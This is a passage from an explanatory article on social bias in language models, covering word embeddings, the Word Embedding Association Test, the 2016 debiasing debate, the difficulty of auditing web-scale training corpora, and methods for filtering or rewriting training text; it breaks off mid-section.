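# Cleaning training text of social bias, and whether to correct what models learn from it

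## How models learn associations from text, and what counts as bias

A language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of a language from a large body of text, called a corpus, and uses them to interpret or produce new text. The largest corpora run to trillions of words, and automatic crawlers collect most of this text from the web. The text contains its writers' prejudices about women, ethnic minorities, old people and many other groups, and a model trained on it learns them too. Researchers call these learned prejudices social bias, and since 2016 they have disagreed about whether to remove it from models and whether doing so is possible.

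Much of that disagreement depends on how a model learns to connect a group of people with a trait. The simplest models that do this are word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

In the 1950s, several linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this the distributional hypothesis and illustrates it with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that come with salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear with similar words.

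A computer can make a similar guess by counting. For each word, it counts how often every other word appears nearby, for instance within four words on either side. Jurafsky and Martin give counts of this kind from Wikipedia, of which these are a small part:

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The usual way to compare two of them is the cosine of the angle between them:

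$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator is large when both words have high counts in the same columns. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps a word from scoring as similar to everything just because it is common. The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", close to the maximum of 1, and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

Vectors of raw counts are as long as the vocabulary and consist mostly of zeros. Modern word embeddings compress them to a few hundred numbers per word. One popular program, word2vec, starts from random vectors and works through the corpus, moving the vector for "apricot" a little closer to those of words that occur beside it, such as "jam", and a little further from those of words picked at random. GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced a year after word2vec appeared, works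 from the table of counts directly. It looks for vectors that come as close as possible to satisfying, for every pair of words *i* and *k* that occur together,

$$w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_k+b_i+\tilde{b}_k=\log X_{ik}$$

Here $X_{ik}$ is the number of times word *k* occurs near word *i*, $\tilde{w}_k$ is a second vector that represents word *k* as a neighbour, and the two *b* terms are single numbers that account for how common each word is. Each neighbour gives one equation, so two words with much the same neighbours have nearly the same set of equations and end up with nearly the same vector. Words used in similar ways therefore lie close together in the space. Stanford NLP, the research group that distributes GloVe, lists "frogs", "toad", "litoria" and "rana" among the words nearest to "frog"; the last two are genera of frogs.

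Directions in the space carry information too. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (roughly, words or parts of words), Pennington and colleagues found "solid" 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" about a twelfth as likely. The ratio was close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and for "fashion", which is related to neither. Because the equation uses logarithms, ratios like these become differences between vectors. The step from "man" to "woman" is therefore roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors.

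The procedure treats every regularity in the counts alike, whether it comes from a definition, a fact about the world or a prejudice. It also picks up regularities that simpler counting would miss. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. A count of word pairs would therefore associate "nurse" with "male". The embedding still places it closer to "female", because the vector depends on all the contexts in which "nurse" occurs and on how similar they are to the contexts of other words. The association is spread over many sentences, most of which need not mention gender.

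Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money share the same vector. Large language models also begin with one vector per token, but then adjust each vector through many layers of computation, based on the tokens around it. Lecture slides from Stanford show that the first few numbers for "bank" are quite different in a sentence about a picnic and a sentence about withdrawing cash. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes large language models as a generalization of the older distributional methods, with the initial token vectors serving as the model's lexicon. These models still learn their representations by predicting words from other words in ordinary text, but an association between, say, nurses and women may now be strong in one sentence and weak in another, which makes it harder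 to measure and edit.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998, measures associations in people by asking them to pair concepts and timing their responses. People respond faster when the two concepts seem to them to belong together. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) built an equivalent test for word embeddings, replacing reaction time with the cosine similarity between vectors. They circulated a draft in August 2016, and *Science* published the final version in April 2017.

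Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists of words. Two are lists of targets, *X* and *Y*, such as names of flowers and names of insects. The other two are lists of attributes, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant words and unpleasant words. For a single word *w*, the association score is its average similarity to the first attribute list minus its average similarity to the second:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

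The effect size then compares the two target lists:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores over both target lists, so *d* cannot exceed 2 when the lists are of equal length. A value near 2 means that the two lists' scores hardly overlap. To judge whether chance could explain a result, the test pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in other ways, and finds the share of these splits that produce a larger difference than the original lists.

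Caliskan and colleagues used the largest set of ready-made GloVe vectors instead of training their own embedding. GloVe's makers had computed these vectors from a web crawl containing 840 billion tokens. The set has 2.2 million distinct tokens, each represented by 300 numbers. Using vectors that anyone could download left the researchers fewer choices to make and meant the results would apply to software already in use.

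They began with an association that worries nobody. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50 and a probability below one in ten million that chance would do as well. They then ran the same calculation on first names. Names typical of European Americans were closer to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than names typical of African Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. The published paper sets these figures beside those from the original experiments on people:

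| Targets | Attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Names of young people, names of old people | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |

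The two columns of figures agree in direction, but their sizes cannot be compared directly because, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of their test are words and not people. An embedding score of 1.81 against a human score of 0.72 does not mean that GloVe is two and a half times as sexist as the public. The test also measures only relative association, so a score of 1.41 means that one list of names is nearer to the pleasant words than the other list is. The second list may not lean towards the unpleasant words at all.

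Within those limits the finding is robust. The team repeated all their tests on word2vec vectors from Google News, a corpus written largely by professional journalists, and again found large and significant effects. They also tested the names from a hiring experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embedding, the two groups of names differed in pleasantness with an effect size of 1.50, or 1.28 with another list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

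Caliskan and colleagues propose that, before turning to other explanations, researchers should rule out the hypothesis that language taught the employers their prejudice. The historian Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, replied that finding a bias in language does not make language its default source. He seems right, because the vectors and the employers show the same bias, and that correlation cannot establish which came first.

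Applying the test to newer models takes some care because a large language model has no single vector for "Emily". *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) also cites evidence that context-dependent vectors are unevenly spread through the space, which makes cosines between them unreliable. One alternative is to test what a model writes. Bai and colleagues devised a test that gives the model a shuffled list of career words and family words and asks it to attach either "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The score is the share of career words assigned to Ben plus the share of family words assigned to Julia, minus 1, so an even-handed model scores 0 and a perfectly stereotyped one scores 1. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models that show little bias when questioned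 openly still show systematic bias on this task.

Researchers still use the method on recent systems. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) gave a version of it to GPT-5.1, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and other models to look for attitudes towards a way of speaking Dutch. But the prompt test and the WEAT measure different things. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that the WEAT examines the representation itself, while a prompt test observes only the model's behaviour, much as the original test does with people. A model could in principle do well on one and badly on the other.

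### Several things called bias

In machine learning, "bias" has a neutral technical meaning. Caliskan and colleagues define it as prior information, which any system needs in order to act intelligently. Associating flowers with pleasantness is a bias in this sense. In ordinary speech, the word means something closer to prejudice, an association that is unjust or does harm. People confuse the two meanings throughout the debate, and the test results show why this is easy to do. The same formula gave 1.50 for flowers and 1.41 for names, and deciding which association is objectionable requires a moral judgement that is not part of the statistics.

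In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a 2016 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan sorted the associations his team had found into three kinds. Some are prejudices that society considers unacceptable. Others are facts about the world, such as the unequal numbers of men and women in many occupations, even where those facts reflect past injustice. The rest are innocent. He wrote that algorithms have no good way to tell the three apart. The team's draft paper used "prejudice" for any unacceptable bias, while the published version called such biases "stereotyped" and kept "prejudiced" for actions based on them. The draft's usage suits a dispute about representations better, since it lets us say that a vector contains a prejudice before anybody has acted on it.

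The source of a bias also matters. Luminoso, a company that makes text-analysis software, explains this using a classification by Suresh and Guttag. Historical bias arises because a model can learn only from existing text, so it picks up past inequalities. This is partly why a system might assume that a "surgeon" must be a man. Sampling bias, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias, arises because some people's views take up more of the web than others'. Collecting text from a wider range of writers could reduce sampling bias but would do much less about historical bias, which would remain even in a perfect sample of everything ever written, because the inequality is in the world or the language. A single association can have both origins, and a WEAT score does not separate them.

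### Two ways of being right

Whether a model with historical bias has made a mistake depends on what one expects of it. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive accuracy, which is how well something matches what it is meant to depict, from normative correctness, which is how well it matches how things ought to be.

Deery and Bailey give the example of a camera that photographs a man robbing a shop. We judge the man by moral standards, which he violates by not paying, but we judge the camera by how accurately it depicts him. It fails if, say, a bad exposure setting distorts his face. Deery and Bailey then imagine the iBlur, a camera that automatically blurs anything morally objectionable. It would be a worse camera and also less useful morally, because the police would have no picture of the robber.

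When Bolukbasi and colleagues used word embeddings trained on Google News to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to...", the result was "homemaker". Deery and Bailey consider this descriptively accurate, because it reflects how people use the words, but normatively wrong, because that usage is sexist. The two standards would conflict less if the world and its language became more equal. Until then, changing the embeddings to better meet one standard can make them worse by the other, and Deery and Bailey base an ethical dilemma on this conflict.

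A model that is accurate about how words are used can be inaccurate about what they mean. Nothing in the definition of "woman" links it to "homemaker" in the way that the definition of "bachelor" links it to "man". A model may also distort usage if its corpus leaves out some speakers, much as Kodak's early colour film rendered dark skin badly because its developers had matched skin tones to a white model. It is harder to decide whether to judge a language model as a recording device, like a camera, or by the standards we apply to people. An embedding that a historian uses to study old newspapers is close to a camera. A system that ranks job applicants takes part in a decision, so the standards for people seem more apt. The choice is difficult because the same vectors can serve both purposes.

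### The summer of 2016

The dispute took shape within about six weeks. In July 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues at Boston University and Microsoft Research showed that gender stereotypes were widespread in the Google News vectors. The occupations furthest towards "she" included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, while those furthest towards "he" included maestro, philosopher and architect. The researchers proposed correcting the vectors directly, with an algorithm that would place gender-neutral words such as "nurse" at equal distances from "he" and "she" but keep associations that are part of a word's definition, such as the one between "man" and "father".

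Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan were then finishing their own study. On 28 July Bryson (2016) wrote on her blog that the repair was fascinating but a "can of worms", and asked whether technology companies should be the ones to set new norms for language. She and her colleagues went further in the draft they released in August. They said they were sceptical of debiasing, arguing that it alters a system's picture of the world when the problem lies in how the system acts on that picture. They did recommend choosing training corpora with as little prejudice as possible. The 2017 paper dropped the open scepticism and described the two projects as complementary.

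Schmidt, who compared the two papers that August, thought they might disagree less than they seemed to. The draft could mean only that engineers should debias vectors when they use them, not before they distribute them. That reading fits much of the text, but the question now extends beyond word embeddings, and three positions on it have developed since. The first is that developers should correct the learned representations, so that every application built on them starts from less prejudiced material. The second is that they should leave the representations as they are, because the associations record how people use language and removing them destroys information. The third is that developers should correct only the model's behaviour, constraining its outputs or decisions without changing what it has learned.

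## Why a web-scale corpus is so hard to audit for bias

All three positions concern a model that has already learned its associations. Training on text without the prejudices would avoid the problem, but to choose or clean a corpus, someone first has to find the prejudice in it. The size of modern corpora is the most obvious obstacle, though probably no longer the most serious.

### Too much to read

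In 2021, one of the largest corpora open to outsiders was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Google researchers made it from one month of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that it contained 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

Corpora have since grown about a hundredfold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique and the rest repeats. Arcee trained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Some public collections are bigger still. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) presents 24 trillion tokens of web text, and *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) offers 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages.

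A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 15 trillion tokens come to about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 28.8 million words. Reading the whole corpus would therefore take about 390,000 person-years:

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times0.75}{240\times60\times2000}\approx 390{,}000$$

The same sum for the corpora above gives these figures:

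| Corpus | Tokens | Person-years to read |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion | about 4,000 |
| Beam, unique text | 13.7 trillion | 357,000 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 443,000 |
| Essential-Web | 24 trillion | 625,000 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion | 781,000 |

The last figure is especially rough, since the number of words per token varies between languages. Computer code makes up 35% of Beam's training mixture, and an auditor looking for prejudice could reasonably skip it. But the unique English web text in Beam's corpus would alone take 144,000 person-years to read. Auditing the raw material would require far more reading, because Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to the research group Epoch AI.

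Even a large team of readers would have trouble agreeing on which text is biased. Oepen and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers of 23 languages to inspect random documents from their collection and mark, among other things, "unnatural" text, such as lists of words meant to attract search engines or obvious machine translation. One Czech inspector marked 34% of the documents as unnatural and another marked 1%. Oepen and colleagues blame the disagreement on loose guidelines and the subjectivity of the notion. Prejudice is surely no easier to define than unnaturalness, so a human audit would need detailed rules and extensive double-checking, which would multiply the hours of work.

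### Mixed and undocumented sources

To judge whether a sentence is prejudiced, a reader also needs to know where it comes from. The same slur can appear in a racist forum, a novel, a court judgment or a conversation among the people it was meant to insult, and only some of these uses are prejudiced. Traditional language datasets often record who wrote the text and why, but Dodge and colleagues point out that crawled text usually lacks this information.

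Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the name "documentation debt" to the problem developers create when they build a dataset without documenting it and it is too large to document afterwards. The term compares this to borrowing because skipping documentation saves work at first but makes it harder later to explain or correct what a model has learned. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they could document within that budget.

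Developers have not followed this advice, as the table above shows. C4 shows what undocumented text can contain. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent search contributed more text to it than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so software probably translated much of that text. US military sites supplied 34 million tokens. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India, with many tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the US. Where a page is hosted is a poor guide to its writer's nationality, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

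The team also looked at what Google's filters had thrown away. One filter removed every document that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, which somebody had originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. To see whose writing this affected, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of American dialects, built from 60 million tweets, to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The filter removed:

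| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because a model built from tweets will misjudge some web pages, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The filter also removed many documents it was not meant to catch. In a random sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters concerned medicine, law and politics. Among 50 removed documents that mentioned the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, and some dealt with same-sex marriage. The attempt to clean the corpus had thus introduced a sampling bias, and nobody outside Google could have measured it from the finished corpus because the evidence was in the discarded text.

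Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, tested whether such problems shrink as a corpus grows and good text dilutes the bad. They compared two versions of LAION, a family of public datasets that pair web images with their captions, one with 400 million pairs and the other with about 2 billion English pairs. They drew 100,000 captions at random from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, 16 million in all, and used a program to estimate how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. A caption failed if any of the three scores exceeded 0.5.

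The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one, a relative increase of about 15%. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. Size may not be the cause either, because LAION's makers had loosened a filter that checks whether a caption matches its image, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. Their result still refutes the idea that a dataset automatically improves as it grows. It is weaker evidence of how much hate the datasets contain, because the program that scored the captions could misjudge them. One caption they print as an example, a plea to tell the man in the picture to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression and so would have counted as a failure.

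C4 and LAION are old by the standards of this field, and outsiders could audit them only because they could obtain the data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that developers who publish a model's learned parameters often keep its training text private. Few projects release everything. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose from one release to the next, separately assesses whether they report the size, languages and subject areas of their data, and whether any third party has direct access to it. A developer can do well on the first three and still leave outsiders with nothing to audit, since a total of 17 trillion tokens, for example, tells us little about how the text describes old people.

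Synthetic text makes origins even harder to trace. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI used language models to generate over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. A rephrased page may keep its original writer's associations, lose some, or pick up others from the model that rewrote it. Even a complete list of source websites would not show an auditor which had happened.

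### What a sample can miss

The usual answer to an unmanageable quantity of anything is to inspect a random sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the documents in a corpus has some fault. The chance that *n* random documents all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

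If a reviewer finds no faults in 4,000 random documents, the true rate of faulty documents may still be as high as about 0.075%, or 7.5 million in a corpus of 10 billion. Documents in Essential-Web average about 1,000 tokens, so one person would need about five weeks to read the 4,000. Lowering the limit to one document in a million would require reading 3 million documents, which would take about 80 person-years.

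Actual inspections tend to be smaller. Oepen and colleagues had 50 to 1,000 documents checked per language, 348 on average. Their 95% confidence interval for the share of pornography in the English documents is 0 to 2%. The English part of the collection has 18 billion documents, so the true number could be anywhere from near zero to about 360 million.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, requires providers of generative AI services to sample every source before and after collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. The definition covers 29 risks, including subversion, pornography, copyright infringement, and discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender,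 age, occupation and health. A reference annex describes how to check the resulting training data. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must pass. They also use keywords or classification software to check at least 10% of all the data, of which 98% must pass.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough for that purpose. If 4% of a corpus is faulty, the sample will usually give an estimate between 3.4% and 4.6%. But even the stricter of the two thresholds would allow 200 million faulty documents in a corpus of 10 billion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, also considers it unclear how enforceable the more demanding measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

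Whether a few million bad documents matter depends on what they are about. They would probably have little effect on a model's associations if they were spread over common subjects. But suppose a small ethnic minority appears in only 100,000 of the 10 billion documents. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of those documents. Even if all of them were hostile, the audit would most likely find none. An auditor can avoid this by searching for the group's name and sampling from the results, which works well for groups the auditor has thought of.

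The best recent evidence on sampling comes from an audit for spam, pornography and gambling, not social bias. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a small sample of each of 11 open Chinese corpora and used it to build a vocabulary, by repeatedly merging the characters that most often occur side by side. Gambling and pornography sites repeat their stock phrases so often that these phrases become single entries in the vocabulary. The researchers then had a language model sort the entries into categories, using web search results for each.

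Analyzing a 0.25% sample was 148 times faster than a full run, and its estimates of how much text fell into each category had a relative error of only 4.25%. But the sample recovered only 77% of the vocabulary entries that the full run produced. By the team's measure, which covers tokens with at least three Chinese characters, the polluted share ranged from 0.50% in the cleanest corpus to 83.38% in the dirtiest. Of the polluted tokens, 96% occurred in only one of the 11 corpora, so a blocklist compiled from one corpus would miss many of the terms in another.

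This success may not carry over to social bias, because a prejudice can appear throughout a corpus without any distinctive vocabulary, whereas gambling sites repeat the same phrases thousands of times.

### When no single document is at fault

All the audits described so far look for bad documents, but much of what a model learns about social groups comes from the proportions among documents that are individually fine. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 true, inoffensive sentences about nurses, of which 900 say "she" and 100 say "he". An inspector with perfect judgement who read them one at a time would pass them all, but a model trained on them would still learn to associate nurses with women.

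Suppose a developer wants equal numbers of sentences about female and male nurses. The developer could delete 800 of the sentences about women, but this would discard four fifths of the text about nurses, along with everything it says about hospitals, wages and night shifts. Changing "she" to "he" in 400 of them would preserve the quantity of text, but the original sentences were true, and any that described real people would become false. The developer could also add 800 new sentences about male nurses. This would probably not be hard, given that DatologyAI has generated trillions of tokens, but the new sentences would describe nurses who do not exist.

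Balancing the pronouns would not fully remove the association either, because it also comes from sentences that never mention gender. An auditor would have to find those sentences too and decide which to change.

C4 contains a real case of the same kind. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on a language model trained on C4. Each question forced a choice between two ethnicities. One described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. Across the whole set, the answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more than almost any other ethnicity. The team then counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab".

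A gap of 7.5 percentage points does not identify any particular document to remove. Closing it by deletion would mean removing about 123,000 of the roughly 412,000 negative words near "Arab", along with the passages around them. Some of those passages are presumably racist, but others must be accurate reports of wars. The word counts correlate with the model's answers, but Dodge and colleagues stress that they did not show causation. Other features of the text could be responsible.

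They also found that the gap depended on the source. It was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. Choosing sources carefully might therefore reduce one bias, but every source has its own slant on many other subjects, and Dodge and colleagues thought it would be very challenging to control many biases at once this way. Deletion has similar side effects. Removing 800 sentences about female nurses also removes 800 sentences about women with jobs, which could strengthen the association between women and the home.

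The proportions in a corpus may also differ from those a model learns from, because developers decide how often training goes through each part. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's training used 1.5 tokens of English web text for every unique token available, 2.3 for code, and only 0.7 for web text in other languages. An auditor who counted associations in the collected text would have to reweight the counts to describe the text used in training.

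### Machines that read the whole corpus

Size alone is no longer a good reason to call a complete audit infeasible, as it was until a few years ago. To build Essential-Web, Essential AI had a large language model label a sample of web pages, then used those labels to train a much smaller model with half a billion parameters. The small model labelled all 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories, including subject, type of page and the level of education a reader would need. This took about 90,000 hours of processor time, or a week on 512 chips, whereas human readers would have needed 625,000 years to read the same text.

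*Essential-Web v1.0* gives the cost of labelling in processor hours, not money. At an assumed 2 dollars per hour on one chip, the labelling cost about 180,000 dollars. Having a larger model read 15 trillion tokens would cost 750,000 dollars at an assumed 5 cents per million tokens. Even if the real price were several times higher, a large company could afford it. So a developer with enough money can now reduce one part of documentation debt by finding out after the fact what subjects and kinds of page a corpus of this size contains.

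None of Essential-Web's 12 categories concerns prejudice. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, by Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM Research (2025), describes a method for detecting it. The method starts with 97 keywords for groups of people, such as "Asian", "Afghan" and "blind". Keywords alone produce many false alarms, because "blind" also occurs in "blind date" and "Asian" in "Asian cuisine". A small language model therefore checks whether each keyword refers to a person's identity. A second small model classifies the sentence's "regard", meaning whether it presents the group positively, neutrally or negatively.

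To find stereotypes, they then score how strongly a word *w*, such as "terrorist", goes with a group *a* and a type of regard *r*:

$$\min\left(\frac{p(w\mid a)}{\operatorname{mean}_{a'}\,p(w\mid a')},\ \frac{p(r\mid w,a)}{\operatorname{mean}_{r'}\,p(r'\mid w,a)}\right)$$

The first fraction is high if the word occurs more often with this group than with comparable groups. The second is high if sentences containing both the word and the group tend to have that type of regard. The score is the smaller of the two, so a word needs both properties to score well. This works better than counting alone, which for "Arab" produced mostly words like "Palestinian" and "Syrian" that reveal little about stereotypes. The combined score put "terrorist" at the top of the negative list and words such as "generosity" and "hospitality" among the positive ones.

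Udagawa and colleagues ran the method on sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl. This is a small fraction of the archive, but they chose small models so that the method could scale. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20%, often because the text was about racists or white supremacists. The result is a good reason to measure bias before correcting it, since people may assume that a web corpus is most negative about minorities.

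Other tools let an auditor search a corpus for exact phrases. Dodge and colleagues put a searchable index of C4 online in 2021. Indexing today's corpora takes longer. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which indexing 83 terabytes took 99 days on a 128-core machine, though more machines would shorten the wait. HPLT 3.0 is about 50 terabytes compressed. Once an index exists, an auditor can look up every passage that mentions a small minority, which largely solves the sampling problem for groups whose names are known. But the auditor has to know what to search for. One of the most widespread polluted phrases in the Chinese corpora was "old driver", a euphemism for a person who shares pornography, and few outsiders would have thought to search for it.

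Automatic judgements have their own weaknesses. On whether a keyword refers to a person's identity, the IBM team's small model and the larger model it was trained to imitate reached an average agreement of 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators did about as well on the few groups that the team checked by hand, so the ambiguity may lie in the language itself. The regard model achieved an accuracy of 0.91, but the team had used two larger language models to check the test answers, so the score is better evidence of agreement between models than of whether people would accept the judgements. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the model that supplied the training labels may have undesirable biases too. Birhane and colleagues describe earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were substantially more likely to label tweets in African American English as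 abusive. A developer who cleaned a corpus with such a detector could repeat the mistake of C4's blocklist.

Even a detector with small error rates can also flag mostly unprejudiced documents when prejudiced ones are rare. Suppose one document in a thousand is prejudiced, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million documents, it would flag 900 prejudiced ones and 9,990 unprejudiced ones, so about eleven in every twelve flags would be wrong. Such a detector is useful for selecting documents for human review but is a poor basis for automatic deletion.

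Bender and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection in 2021, arguing that no audit of a language model could find every bias. Auditors have to decide beforehand which groups to examine, and they tend to start from categories that American law protects, though other societies discriminate on other grounds. The objection applies equally to corpora. The IBM taxonomy covers ten classes of attribute but leaves out age, marital status and political belief, so an audit that uses it cannot detect prejudice against old people, however many documents it covers. Language models may well be able to suggest groups that a human auditor would overlook, and Udagawa and colleagues propose using them to extend the list. Bender and colleagues also noted that people disagree about what counts as offensive and that their views change, and more computing power does not settle such disagreements.

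A developer can have its own corpus read from beginning to end, but a regulator or university researcher without access to the text may know only the number of tokens. For outsiders, the main obstacle to auditing many current models is now the developer's choice to keep the corpus secret, rather than its size.

A machine can find every sentence about nurses in a corpus and count the pronouns, but someone still has to decide what the proportion should be. Possible targets include equal numbers, the actual share of men in the profession and the existing 900 to 100. Udagawa and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they tried to correct the imbalances they had found. They deleted negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. This cut the frequency of "supremacist" in sentences about white people to 19% of its former level, and of "terrorist" in sentences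 about Arabs to 46%, while positive words became slightly more common. One of the sentences that the procedure marks for possible deletion reports that three white men shouted racist comments as they assaulted someone. If the report is accurate, deleting it would make the corpus more balanced but would also remove a fact. Because of the cost, the team did not train a language model on the balanced text, so their figures don't show how much a model's associations would change.

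## What happens when training text is filtered, rewritten or rebalanced

Finding out how altered text changes a model's associations requires training a model on it, and several teams have now done so. They tested deleting text that contains certain words, deleting text that a program scores as harmful, having a language model rewrite the text, and changing the gender or ethnicity of the people it mentions.

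### How each method works

The simplest method is to delete any document or sentence that contains a word on a blocklist, as Google did when it made C4. The choice of list determines which kind of harmful text is removed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran two lists over the same web pages. The list used for C4 mostly matched sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". Hatebase, a list of slurs, matched "slave" and "blacks", but also the harmless phrase "married to".

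A classifier gives each passage a score, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Most of these classifiers look for toxicity. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines this as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity overlaps with prejudice but isn't the same. "Women make wonderful nurses but rarely good surgeons" is prejudiced but polite, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass it, though it might well flag a furious post by a victim of racism.

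Some developers delete text that scores above a fixed threshold for harmful content, while others delete a fixed share of the highest-scoring text. The makers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model from 2025, scored documents in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each. Their classifiers targeted prejudice more directly than most, because a training example counted as harmful if it showed any of five problems, including racial, gender and religious bias. Removing a fixed share avoids comparing scores between languages, but it removes 5% of the documents whether 1% or 10% are harmful. The filter covered only nine of the 1,811 languages in the corpus.

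Most developers reveal less than this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering for harm in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models. Those developers may still have filtered their training text. According to Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most leading laboratories use at least a basic filter as part of their safety work.

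Rewriting is meant to remove the offence and keep the information. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) gave toxic sentences to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and asked it to rewrite them so that they kept their meaning but were no longer toxic or hateful.

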